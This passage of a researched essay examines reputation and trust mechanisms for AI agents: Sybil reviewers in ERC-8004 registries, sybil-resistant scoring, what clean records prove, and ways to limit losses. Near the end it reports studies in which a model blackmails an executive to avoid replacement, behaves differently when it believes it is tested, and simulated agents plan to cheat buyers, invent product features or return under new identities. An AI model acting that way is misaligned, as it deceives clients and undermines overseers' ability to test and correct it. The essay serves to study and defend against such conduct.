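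The largest group, 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain with a common funder, is harder to interpret. They wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain. The entries were clearly automated, but 73% of them gave a score of 70, an odd choice if the aim was to promote the agents. Some automated feedback has a legitimate purpose. In the dataset of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, a single account wrote 645 of the 980 entries, nearly all about whether agents were online or trustworthy, and the author attributes them to automated monitoring.

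Even honest feedback can mislead a client. If one monitoring company posts honest reports from 20 accounts, a reader might count them as 20 satisfied clients.

The audit also lacks a baseline for how often ordinary accounts on these networks share a root. If 85% of randomly chosen accounts on Base did, a figure of 90.6% for reviewers would be little evidence of Sybil behavior. The rule can also miss an attacker who funds each account through a separate exchange. The percentages are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of Sybil reviewers. The abstract says these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but *AgentValve* describes the same result more cautiously, as participation in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

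The study shows that people can change scores cheaply and that some probably have. It did not measure whether any client hired a worse agent or lost money as a result, and Xiong and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### The designers' position

De Rossi and colleagues warned that a summary which doesn't filter by reviewer is open to spam and Sybil attacks, and they never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. They wrote: "The protocol's contribution is to make signals public and use the same schema." They expected some of the scoring services built on top to rate the reviewers. The deployed summary function returns an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include.

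By this account, the audit mostly tests a use that the designers advised against. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response. They accept that the openness is deliberate but argue that the suggested defences don't yet work. Filtering by tag fails when scores under one tag use different scales, and filtering by reviewer requires knowing which reviewers to trust.

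Some services have begun to supply such filters. Quicknode's site penalises feedback from accounts with little history. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a format that reviewers must follow to be eligible for its list of trusted reviewers. Trust Agent counts all reviewers with the same first funder as one vote, and acknowledges that reviewers with different funders may still be dishonest. The audit covered the raw ledger and did not test whether these filters lead clients to better agents.

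Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the standard:

1. Define a single test of whether a registration belongs to a working agent, and hide those that fail it from searches.
2. Give every tag a unit, a range and a direction, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, limit how much each reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores with many separate reviewers who have evidence.
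4. Require every entry to cite a payment or task that others can verify, or at least report how many entries do.
5. Make it more expensive to influence a score as the value at stake rises, for instance with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
6. Group reviewers by funder or by verified identity, cap each group's influence, and stop an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent.

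They did not build or test these changes. The first two still look worthwhile, since they would put little burden on honest users. Requiring payment evidence would stop reviewers who have never paid anyone, but not operators who pay their own agents. Deposits might also deter honest clients, who gain nothing from leaving feedback.

The last recommendation depends heavily on how the registry forms the groups. If it grouped reviewers by first funder alone, thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange could share a single reviewer's influence. A client might even lose the right to review an agent because the agent's owner had used the same exchange. Verified identities would avoid this, but reviewers would lose some privacy.

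### Changes since the audit

The most important missing part is the validation registry, which could hold evidence that someone had checked an agent's work. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as pending on every main network and running only on test networks, while a working group was still deciding how to handle attestations from protected hardware. When 0G Labs (2026) added the standard to its blockchain in June, it deployed only the identity and reputation registries. In July the company still described ERC-8004 as a draft.

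Developers have meanwhile built validators. In the public discussion of ERC-8004 (De Rossi and colleagues), one team described a system on a Base test network that lets anyone dispute a computation within 24 hours. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, which a contract can check, and the loser forfeits a deposit. This could catch an agent that ran the wrong program but could not show that a security audit had been thorough. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a companion standard, covers checks on registered agents, including whether an agent's wallet appears in a threat database, which might expose a known thief but not a careless auditor.

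Later totals are larger but hard to compare with the audit. On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations and 527,270 feedback entries across 26 blockchains, with 79% of the feedback on Base. They took their totals from a public interface, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain's own event records for the audit. For BNB Smart Chain, Jin and colleagues give 11,705 entries, fewer than half of the 29,444 that the audit found in May, even though nobody can delete an entry. The two counting methods must therefore differ, so the difference in totals is only a rough measure of growth.

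*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum by OB-David, found, like the audit, that few agents there have any feedback. By 9 June, 95% of agents had no reviewer, and agents rarely rated one another. Only 35 of some 34,000 registered agents had five or more reviewers. A buyer who wanted references from at least five clients could choose only from those 35, and would still have to check whether the clients were independent. Readers commenting on the study suggested that agents may be dealing with one another elsewhere without recording it on Ethereum, where fees are high.

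### Which findings apply to credentials from chosen issuers

The cost figures do not apply to a shop that accepts credentials only from three testing laboratories. To add an entry to the public ledger, an attacker needs a new account and a fraction of a cent. To influence the shop, the attacker must deceive or bribe a laboratory, or steal its private key. The shares of flagged reviewers do not apply either, because opening a thousand new accounts does not add an issuer to the shop's list. A shop that accepts credentials from any past client, however, is in much the same position as a reader of the ledger.

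The problem with scales applies almost unchanged to W3C credentials, since their issuers can also choose their own terms and units. Thin records are a problem here too. Careful checks take more work than quick ratings, so an agent will probably collect fewer credentials from selected issuers than it could collect ratings from clients.

The lack of evidence in the registries is partly a problem for credentials too. A laboratory that signs a credential risks its reputation, which gives it a reason not to invent a test. But the registries held only 772 payment proofs among 155,300 entries, which suggests that issuers will seldom attach evidence if it is optional. A buyer who wants evidence should refuse credentials without it.

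One clear advantage of the ledger is that every entry is public, including those no agent would have chosen to show. This allowed Xiong and colleagues to find the 80 accounts on Base. If agents had held the feedback as private credentials instead, each buyer would have seen a few perfect references with valid signatures, and nobody could have noticed that the issuers all behaved alike. A shop that accepts credentials from unfamiliar clients could recover some of this protection by asking them to publish a hash of each reference, with the date and their own identifier, in a public log.

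## Limiting what fake identities can gain

The shop might see in a public log that forty unfamiliar clients praised the candidate, but it couldn't tell from the log whether they are forty companies or one person with forty keys. New identities cost little or nothing, so an attacker can always collect more endorsements than an honest newcomer. Proof of personhood would limit how many identities each person can have. The alternative is to accept that some identities are fake and compute scores so that the fakes gain little.

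### Copying the whole network

Counting endorsements doesn't work, because a thousand fake identities can give an agent a thousand endorsements. A better rule gives an endorsement more weight if other members have endorsed the endorser. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, ranks web pages this way, using links as endorsements. But fake identities can still add weight to their endorsements by endorsing one another.

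Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule can be safe from this. A rule is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of endorsements matters. That sounds fair, since nobody gets special treatment, and PageRank has this property. A short argument shows why it is dangerous:

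1. Take a network in which agent A has the highest score and the attacker has a low one.
2. The attacker creates a fake twin of every member, and makes the twins endorse one another exactly as the originals do.
3. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping every member's name with its twin's leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged.
4. A symmetric rule must therefore give A and A's twin the same score.

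The attacker owns the twin, and so ties for first place without any honest endorsements. The only symmetric rules that prevent this are useless because they always rank everyone equally. In the lecture notes *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) states a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule protects the ranking even against an attacker who can add only one identity.

A real attacker would not need to copy everyone, but even reposting all 155,300 feedback entries in the ERC-8004 registries would cost about $620 at the median fees that Xiong and colleagues found there.

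### Starting from members the reader trusts

The copying argument fails if trust has to start from a particular member. Suppose the rule measures how much trust reaches each agent from the shop. The attacker can create a twin of the shop, but the rule still starts from the real one, so the two halves are no longer interchangeable. No trust reaches the twins unless a real member endorses one of them. The resulting scores are not universal, however, because another client would start elsewhere and get different results.

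EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few pre-trusted members that everyone shares. Each member divides its trust among the others according to how well its dealings with them went. If c_ij is the share that member i gives to member j, the scores t satisfy

t_j = (1 − a) Σ_i c_ij t_i + a p_j,

where p_j is member j's share of the starting trust, which is zero unless j is pre-trusted, and a is a number between 0 and 1. One can picture an inspector who starts at a pre-trusted member and follows endorsements at random, but returns to the start with probability a at each step. A member's score is the share of time the inspector spends there.

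Suppose a testing laboratory is the only pre-trusted member and a = 0.2. The laboratory divides its trust equally between auditors A and B. B trusts only the laboratory, while A divides its trust between the laboratory and a third auditor, X, which belongs to an attacker.

| Member | Score if X endorses the laboratory | Score if X and a fake endorse only each other |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.51 | 0.38 |
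| A | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| X | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| X's fake | None | 0.14 |

With one fake, X overtakes both honest auditors, because an inspector who reaches X keeps circling between X and the fake. But however many fakes X adds, a closed group can hold at most 1/a times the trust that flows into it at each step, which is five times here. If A stops endorsing X, the whole group's score falls to zero.

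The method depends on the choice of pre-trusted members, since an attacker who corrupts one receives trust directly from the source. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) says that this reliance prevents EigenTrust from being fully distributed. That matters less to the shop, which already has to decide which issuers to believe.

### Maximum flow and the cut bound

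Another method treats trust like water in pipes. Each endorsement is a pipe with a fixed capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the reader. Suppose the shop trusts a laboratory and a consultancy, and the consultancy has carelessly endorsed an attacker.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Shop to laboratory | 5 |
| Shop to consultancy | 3 |
| Laboratory to candidate | 4 |
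| Consultancy to candidate | 2 |
| Consultancy to attacker | 1 |
| Attacker to each of 100 fakes | 100 |
| Each fake to the attacker's agent | 100 |

The maximum flow can be found by picking a route, sending as much as its narrowest link allows, subtracting that amount from every link on the route, and repeating until no route has room left. In more complex networks, the method must also reroute earlier flow when needed. The candidate receives 4 through the laboratory and 2 through the consultancy, for a score of 6. The attacker's agent scores only 1, even though its fakes endorse it with a total capacity of 10,000.

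A cut explains why. Divide the members into two groups, with the shop in one and the agent being scored in the other. Everything that reaches the agent has to cross from the first group to the second, so the flow can't exceed the total capacity of the links that cross. The max-flow min-cut theorem adds that the maximum flow equals the smallest total that any such division gives. If the attacker and all its identities are in the second group and everyone else is in the first, the only link that crosses is the consultancy's endorsement. Therefore

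score of any fake ≤ total capacity of links from honest members to the attacker's identities.

This bound does not depend on links among the fakes, so adding ten thousand more fakes linked only to each other would not raise it. But if the attacker tricked the laboratory into giving an endorsement of 3, the score of the attacker's agent would rise from 1 to 4.

Adding fake identities can't lower an honest agent's score either, because extra endorsements never reduce the maximum flow. But an attacker that honest members already trust can hurt a rival by redirecting its endorsement. Suppose the shop trusts X with capacity 3, X endorses a rival with 3, and another of the shop's contacts endorses the rival with 1. The rival scores 4 and X scores 3. If X moves its endorsement to a fake that nobody trusts, the rival drops to 1 and X ranks higher. According to Loiseau's notes, maximum flow therefore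 protects scores but not rankings. Stannat and colleagues say that it protects both, which this example contradicts.

Loiseau's notes list another method, PathRank, which protects both. It ranks members by their distance from the starting point, so it ignores much of the information in the network. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) describes a general tendency for reputation systems to be less informative when they are harder to manipulate.

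### Using one endorsement a hundred times

The cut bound applies to each fake separately. In the example, each of the attacker's 100 fakes has a score of 1. If the shop paid $500 in advance to any agent with a score of at least 1, one careless endorsement would let the attacker take the money and disappear 100 times.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied this problem in networks whose members work for one another without payment, such as file-sharing networks. An accounting mechanism scores each member by the work it has done minus the work it has received. The paper considers mechanisms that meet four conditions:

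- Agents that have not dealt with anybody have no effect on the scores of others.
- Renaming agents makes no difference, as long as the agent computing the scores keeps its place.
- In at least some networks, one favourable report from a neighbour is enough to raise a stranger's score above the default.
- No agent can gain by misreporting its own dealings.

Every such mechanism is open to the following attack. Agent j earns agent i's trust by doing 10 units of work for it. Agent j then creates fake identities and reports that each has done 10 units of work for j. Agent i can't tell these identities from real strangers with the same references, so it works for them. Once they use up their scores, j creates more.

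Seuken and Parkes concluded that the attacker gains without doing any work. Stannat and colleagues objected that j first had to do 10 real units of work for i, and that this work should count. If it does, the original theorem fails, and by their account Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding the condition that a second fake identity does not lower the first one's score. The attacker's gain then grows with every fake, while the work required stays at 10 units. BarterCast, a file-sharing system based on maximum flow, meets this condition, so it is open to the attack.

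Seuken and Parkes (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. If an agent that trusts another must also trust everyone the other vouches for, however many there are, it can't be safe from unlimited exploitation. A weaker form of transitive trust can prevent unlimited gains but still allows limited ones.

Seuken and Parkes distinguish reputation, such as a web page's high rank, which lasts however many people visit, from accounting, such as a work network in which members use up their scores by receiving work. By this test, an agent that robs its clients is closer to the accounting case, since each theft uses up one identity's good name and the attacker moves on to the next.

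One remedy is to make an attacker's fake identities share a score, so that together they get no more than one would alone. Methods based on random walks come close to this, as in the EigenTrust example, where extra fakes only divided a limited total. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing also gives honest agents less than they deserve. A laboratory that certifies 500 good auditors would pass on to each only 1/500 of the trust it could give to a single auditor.

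Another remedy, from the 2011 paper, is to recompute an agent's score with each possible group of up to K members removed in turn, and keep the lowest result. To guard against two fakes among the candidate's nine issuers, the shop would compute 46 scores: one with all nine issuers, nine with one missing and 36 with two missing. But an honest auditor with only two references would score as if it had none. An attacker can also create a third fake, so the method makes most sense where identities are fairly expensive.

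### A conjectured three-way trade-off

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a decentralised reputation system cannot be generalisable, trustless and Sybil-resistant all at once. A generalisable system can score any kind of contribution, a trustless system doesn't rely on particular trusted parties, and in a Sybil-resistant system nobody can gain unfairly by running many identities.

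Nasrulin and colleagues support the conjecture with three families of designs. A trusted scorekeeper can judge any kind of work and check identities, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs remove the need for that trust, but work only for contributions that a machine can verify, such as storage or computation. Feedback from members covers any kind of work without a central authority, but is vulnerable to fake identities. These examples make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it, since a design outside the three families might work. For example, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), which Nasrulin and colleagues do not discuss, proposes a system with a strong correctness guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. A shop that accepts credentials only from chosen laboratories has in effect given up the second property, working without a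 trusted party.

MeritRank itself aims for tolerance, meaning that an attacker's gain stays below a fixed multiple of the reputation it earned honestly. It modifies existing methods in three ways:

- It divides each member's endorsements by their total, so that endorsing more agents gives each of them less.
- It ends a random walk with probability α at every step. With α = 0.4, only about 8% of walks last longer than five steps, so long chains of fakes gain little.
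- It reduces an agent's score by a share β if most of the walks that reach the agent pass through a single member.

The last rule would catch the attacker's agent in the flow example, because all its trust comes through the consultancy. It would also penalise an honest newcomer who has had only one client.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these changes on about three years of likes, replies and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that its members run on a blockchain. The network had 2,057 members and 35,853 links. In the simulations, one of the ten most reputable members turned attacker and added fake identities every week. The α and β rules both limited what the attacker gained, and β distorted the scores less. A fourth change, which gave old endorsements less weight, let the attacker gain more, because it favours recent endorsements and an attacker can keep creating new fakes.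 This is another reason to be careful with the forgetting factors that many scoring rules use.

### Ratings built from payments

The flow example used invented capacities. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead, and an attacker can't pay outsiders without losing money. The paper comes from Circle Research, part of the company that issues the digital dollar USDC. Its data cover 66.1 million payments, totalling $6.1 million, made through x402, the payment protocol for agents, between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains, and the median payment was one cent.

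Their system, Anduin, rates providers separately for each buyer:

1. It lists the buyer's known providers, which are those the buyer has paid within a set period, 90 days in the main test.
2. It finds the co-users, other buyers who have paid at least one of the same providers.
3. It lists the candidates, providers that a co-user has paid but the buyer has not.
4. It measures how much can flow from the buyer through known providers and co-users to each candidate. The capacity of each link is the amount paid.

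Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The paper offers three ratings:

| Rating | Treatment of the buyer's $4 | Candidate's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | The co-users share it | 4 |
| Summed flow | Each co-user gets a separate copy, and uses 4 and 1 of it | 5 |
| Amplified flow | The co-users share two copies, one for each of them | 8 |

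Plain flow often fails to separate candidates because the buyer's own spending limits the flow to many of them. It gave several candidates the same score for 78% of buyers. The other two ratings give more weight to agreement among many co-users.

The main theorem applies the cut bound. If an attacker pays a total of m dollars to providers it doesn't control, then under all three ratings

rating of the attacker's provider ≤ m,

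however many fake buyers the attacker creates. The paper states two assumptions. Anyone can create accounts and move money between them for a small fee, and the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. The proof needs a third assumption, that no honest co-user has ever paid the attacker's provider. Every route to that provider must then pass from a known provider to a fake buyer. The capacities of these links are the payments that the fakes made to honest providers. Together the links form a cut, and their total is m. The fakes can also pay the attacker's provider millions of dollars, which costs only fees because the money stays with the attacker, but those links lie beyond the cut.

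Plain flow also limits each provider's score to the total the buyer has spent with the providers it knows, however much an attacker spends.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings by computing them from payments up to 21 June and checking which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They counted only providers with at least two paying customers. Of 136,646 buyers, 3,656 paid anyone again in those 30 days, and 813 of these paid a new provider that counted. The test therefore covers 0.6% of buyers, who were more active than most.

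The researchers also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider to the top of these buyers' lists. They compared the flow ratings with a plain count of payments and with collaborative filtering, which counts how many co-users have paid a candidate.

| Rating | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 | Cost of a top-five place for all 813 | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
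|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | Not given |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $1.86 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $289 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $291 |

The lists averaged 381 candidates, so a random guess would put the right provider first about 0.3% of the time. Amplified flow was nearly as accurate as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. With the payment count, an attacker could buy a place in the top 25 for $310. That method looks safest for first place only because one provider was so busy that an attacker would need 12.8 million payments to overtake it.

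The paper's introduction reports an accuracy of 23.6% for amplified flow, but that figure is for a version that uses the logarithm of the amounts paid. The attack costs are for a version that uses dollars plus fees, which has an accuracy of 22.8%. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider was more accurate than either, at 25.5%. The researchers did not estimate the cost of attacking that version, because an attacker would have to spend time as well as money.

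### What the price of an attack leaves out

The 813 buyers had spent a total of $41,331 in 90 days, and capturing first place on all their lists cost 20% of that. An attacker who could divert more than a fifth of their spending to its own provider would make a profit. The largest buyer was a much better target, because first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 it had spent. Capturing all 813 cost only about $10 per buyer because one payment to a popular provider counts towards the ratings that many buyers see.

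To raise its rating, the attacker has to buy real services from honest providers. If it needs those services anyway, the attack may cost it only the fees.

The test also measured how well a rating predicts whom the buyer pays next, regardless of whether the buyer is satisfied afterwards. Slightly more than half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers needed the service only once, but others may have been disappointed, and Anduin counts both as support for the provider. The data may also include fake customers, like the suspect reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries, because the researchers removed only payments that accounts made to themselves.

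The assumption that no honest buyer has paid the attacker may be the easiest to break. Ramji and colleagues reason that such a payment "would reflect genuine service, not manipulation". But a provider could sell accurate data at a fair price for two months, collect a high rating from real customers, and then start sending them invented data. It would have made money while building the rating instead of paying for it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it limits only what fake customers can add to a score.

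New buyers see no ratings because they have no known providers, and a new provider receives none until a co-user pays it. The paper suggests that newcomers start from a curated list. A buyer's first payment is then enough to produce some ratings, but they all depend on the other customers of the provider it paid.

### Fake issuers in place of fake buyers

The same argument works for credentials, with fake issuers in place of fake buyers. The shop gives each issuer it knows a capacity. Issuers sign credentials that vouch for other issuers, forming chains that connect the shop to clients and laboratories it has never dealt with. The last credential in each chain is about the agent. Fake issuers can sign any number of credentials for one another and for the attacker's agent, but the agent's score can't exceed the total capacity of the credentials in which honest issuers vouch for the attacker's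 identities.

The bound still holds if the shop sees only part of the network, because leaving out a link can lower a score but never raise it. An agent therefore has good reason to show the chain that connects it to the shop. It can still hide its failures, because flow counts only endorsements, not bad reports. The shop could read complaints separately and consider only those from issuers that its trust can reach, since a competitor could otherwise invent unhappy clients.

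However, the bound is no longer in dollars, because an honest issuer can vouch for a stranger without spending anything, whereas a fake buyer has to pay an honest provider before it can pass on any trust. Raskar and colleagues' trust zones have this risk, since one carelessly issued cross-signature could admit a whole zone of fake issuers. The shop should therefore limit how much trust a single cross-signature can pass on.

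The shop could make fake references cost the attacker money again by copying Anduin more closely. If the shop has paid the laboratory $2,000, it could count an unfamiliar client's reference only up to the amount that the laboratory confirms this client has also paid it. Fifty fake clients who had spent a total of $1,500 there could then give the attacker's agent a rating of at most 1,500. But genuine clients would have to reveal which laboratory they use, and references from those who use a different one would not count. An attacker who hopes to steal thousands of card numbers might also be willing to pay $1,500.

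Payments and endorsements also pass on different kinds of trust. A client that pays the same laboratory as the shop is more expensive to fake, but the payment doesn't show that the client can recognise a good audit. Likewise, an excellent auditor may be a poor judge of other auditors. Issuers should therefore use separate credentials for "does good work" and "judges work well", and only the second should extend a chain. The shop should also keep its chains short, since each step relies on one more party's judgement.

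A corrupt issuer inside the network can still certify a thousand agents and give each one the full score that the issuer's own standing allows. This hardly matters to a shop that hires one auditor, because the shop can be cheated only once before it stops trusting the issuer. But a marketplace that places thousands of jobs a day could lose money on all thousand agents before the first complaint arrives. The marketplace would do better to give each issuer a fixed amount of trust to divide among the agents it certifies, although an honest issuer that certifies many agents would then have less to give each one.

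## Deciding how much to risk on a record

Suppose a record has passed every test described so far. Trusted issuers signed it, nothing is missing, and experts checked all 300 jobs and found no failures. The shop still has to decide how much it can afford to lose if job 301 goes wrong. This maximum loss is the shop's exposure, and reducing it is often easier than learning more about the agent.

### What a clean record rules out

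An agent that fails at a rate ε completes n independent jobs without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

ε ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one agent in 20 would complete 300 jobs without a failure.

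The approximation is poor for short records. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when agents may act without a person's approval, uses the exact formula and finds that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. That is a worst case. The beta method's best guess for the chance of failure on the eleventh job is 1/12, or about 8%.

| Clean jobs | Chance of failure on the next job (beta method) | 95% upper bound | Chance of a failure in the next 100 jobs, at that bound |
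|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.01% | 1% |

An auditor that does one job a week would need almost six years to complete 300 jobs and 577 years to complete 30,000, so its own record can never show that disasters are as rare as one in 10,000. Telling two good agents apart also takes a long record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 138 clean trials only double the odds in favour of a better agent, and it takes 458 to raise those odds tenfold.

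These figures assume that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before treating a finding of no harm as reassuring. If clients notice only half of all failures, the true failure rate could still be 2% after 300 jobs without a complaint.

### Why the next job may not resemble the last 300

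The rule also treats the jobs as independent and the next one as more of the same. Agents often break both assumptions.

A new model can make much of a record irrelevant, as in the earlier example of 400 audits. Suppose 280 of the 300 jobs used an older model. If the shop counts only tests of the current software version, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does, n falls to 20 and the upper bound rises from 1% to 14%.

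Repeated attempts at similar jobs provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different jobs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published evaluation results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from many attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. Likewise, 300 audits of one client's weekly updates are weaker evidence than audits of 300 different checkouts.

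Human review can make an agent's record look better than the agent's own work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a reviewer catches the bad results, a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer. A shop that plans to use the agent's report without review needs to know how often the agent fails when no one checks its work.

Attackers pick the jobs on which an agent is weakest, and they can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that the risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose an attacker needs three tricks in a row to make an auditing agent leak a client's code, and each trick works one time in ten. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of success. If the attacker can resume from the last trick that worked, the chance is 99.8%. A laboratory that restarted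 after every failure would probably report no leaks in 100 attempts, even though an attacker who could resume would almost always get the code in as many.

Finally, an agent may notice that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) suggests that this can affect behaviour. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a laboratory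 test that finds no problems is better evidence if it looked like an ordinary paid job.

### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on a large one

A perfect record can also come from an agent that has never had a good opportunity to cheat. Let p be the profit on each honest job. Let d, the discount factor, be the present value of one dollar earned on the next job. It is less than 1 because later money is worth less and because the next job may never come. An honest agent can look forward to profits worth

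dp + d²p + d³p + … = dp/(1 − d).

If cheating would end all its future work, the agent has a financial reason to stay honest only while the extra gain G from cheating on the current job satisfies

G ≤ dp/(1 − d).

With a profit of $2 per job and d = 0.99, the right-hand side is $198. The agent could do 10,000 such jobs perfectly and still gain by stealing $5,000 the first time a client gives it the chance. Its good ratings help it get that chance, but its future small jobs are still worth only $198 to it.

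The true limit is often lower. If the agent has an even chance of getting caught, it would lose $99 on average. If it can take a new name and return to full business after missing 20 jobs, it would lose about $36. An agent about to leave the market would lose nothing. A better reputation can raise the limit by bringing more profitable work, but Gatta and colleagues found that the amount available to steal can grow faster.

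Simulated sellers readily find this opportunity. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-4o bought and sold goods whose quality only the seller knew. When ratings were the only safeguard, all the sellers said they planned to exploit the end of the market, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. About 23% planned to exploit differences in value between sales, which in research on reputation usually means earning trust on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones. These results come from asking the sellers about their intentions, and the sellers ran on an old model in a market where lying paid $6 per item and honesty at most $4. The paper also cites research on people, in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site, though some of them may have just lost interest.

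The formula also assumes that whoever controls the agent responds to incentives. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model may not. The simulated merchants in the study invented product features to attract buyers. Lowering a merchant's reputation hardly changed this, even with a general reminder to reflect. The merchants invented much less when the software told them, after each fall in their score, to reconsider what might have caused it. A financial penalty may therefore work only through an operator who sees the loss and changes the agent.

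Clients rarely know an agent's profit, discount factor or plans, so they should limit what any agent can take or damage, however high its score.

### Five ways to limit a loss

| Limit | What it protects | Who pays for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The fee | Mostly the agent, which waits for its money | Someone must judge the work |
| Deposit | Losses up to the amount deposited | The agent, whose money is tied up | A theft may be worth more than the deposit |
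| Staged access | Data, keys and systems not yet opened | The client, through delay | The agent may wait for the last stage |
| Stricter checks | Harm that a check can find in time | Usually the client | A good check can cost as much as the job |
| Insurance | Covered losses, up to the policy limit | Whoever pays the premium | Exclusions, and an insurer that refuses to pay |

Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for escrow in which an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the client gets it back. If the shop pays $2,000 for an audit but could lose $500,000 from stolen card data, escrow covers only the $2,000. The shop may not get even that back if the evaluator can't recognise a careless audit.

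A deposit can cover more than the fee. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers could deposit $8 to back a claim of high quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. A seller caught lying lost the $8, which turned a $6 profit into a $2 loss. Lying was less profitable than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeits fell from 46 of 357 sales to 14 of 462, on average over five runs. When the researchers told sellers about a price war, the deposit made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeits with it and 9.8 without. Buyers there always learned the true quality after buying, but the shop might not learn about a missed flaw for months, so it would have to hold the deposit that long.

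Deposits can also become very expensive. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, an agent can earn a fee of 6% of the business or steal 70% of it. A deposit of 64% removes the immediate advantage of stealing, ignoring the cost of starting again. If tying up money costs 5% per period, the required deposit rises to 67% and costs the agent 3.4% of its business, more than half its fee. Gatta and colleagues warn that even larger deposits might make honest work unattractive, but they leave that case for later research.

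Staged access has fewer drawbacks in an audit than in many other jobs. The auditor can work on a copy of the checkout with invented card numbers and no live keys, so it has no card data to steal. It could still sell a flaw it found, but the shop can reduce the potential loss by sending only a few orders through the new code at first.

Checks should be stricter when more is at stake. In the design by Chishti and colleagues, an agent with weak evidence for a $10 million audit either loses the job or makes a larger deposit, and any violation leads to stricter checks later. People tend instead to check a trusted seller less. Yang and colleagues built this tendency into their market and calculated that the penalty per lie would have to be about 4.6 times as severe for the most trusted sellers as for the least trusted to deter them equally. The exact figure depends on an assumption about how fast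 scrutiny declines, not on measurements of real buyers.

Insurance is the only limit in the table that can spread a large loss over many clients. An insurer that covers losses from bad audits has a reason to study agents' records, and its premium puts a price on the risk for clients. At a failure rate of 1%, covering a $500,000 loss costs $5,000 on average before the insurer's expenses, more than twice the fee for the audit. Insurers also need data on past claims, which hardly exist for agents whose models change every few months. An insured operator may take less care, so the policy should leave the operator to bear part of each loss.

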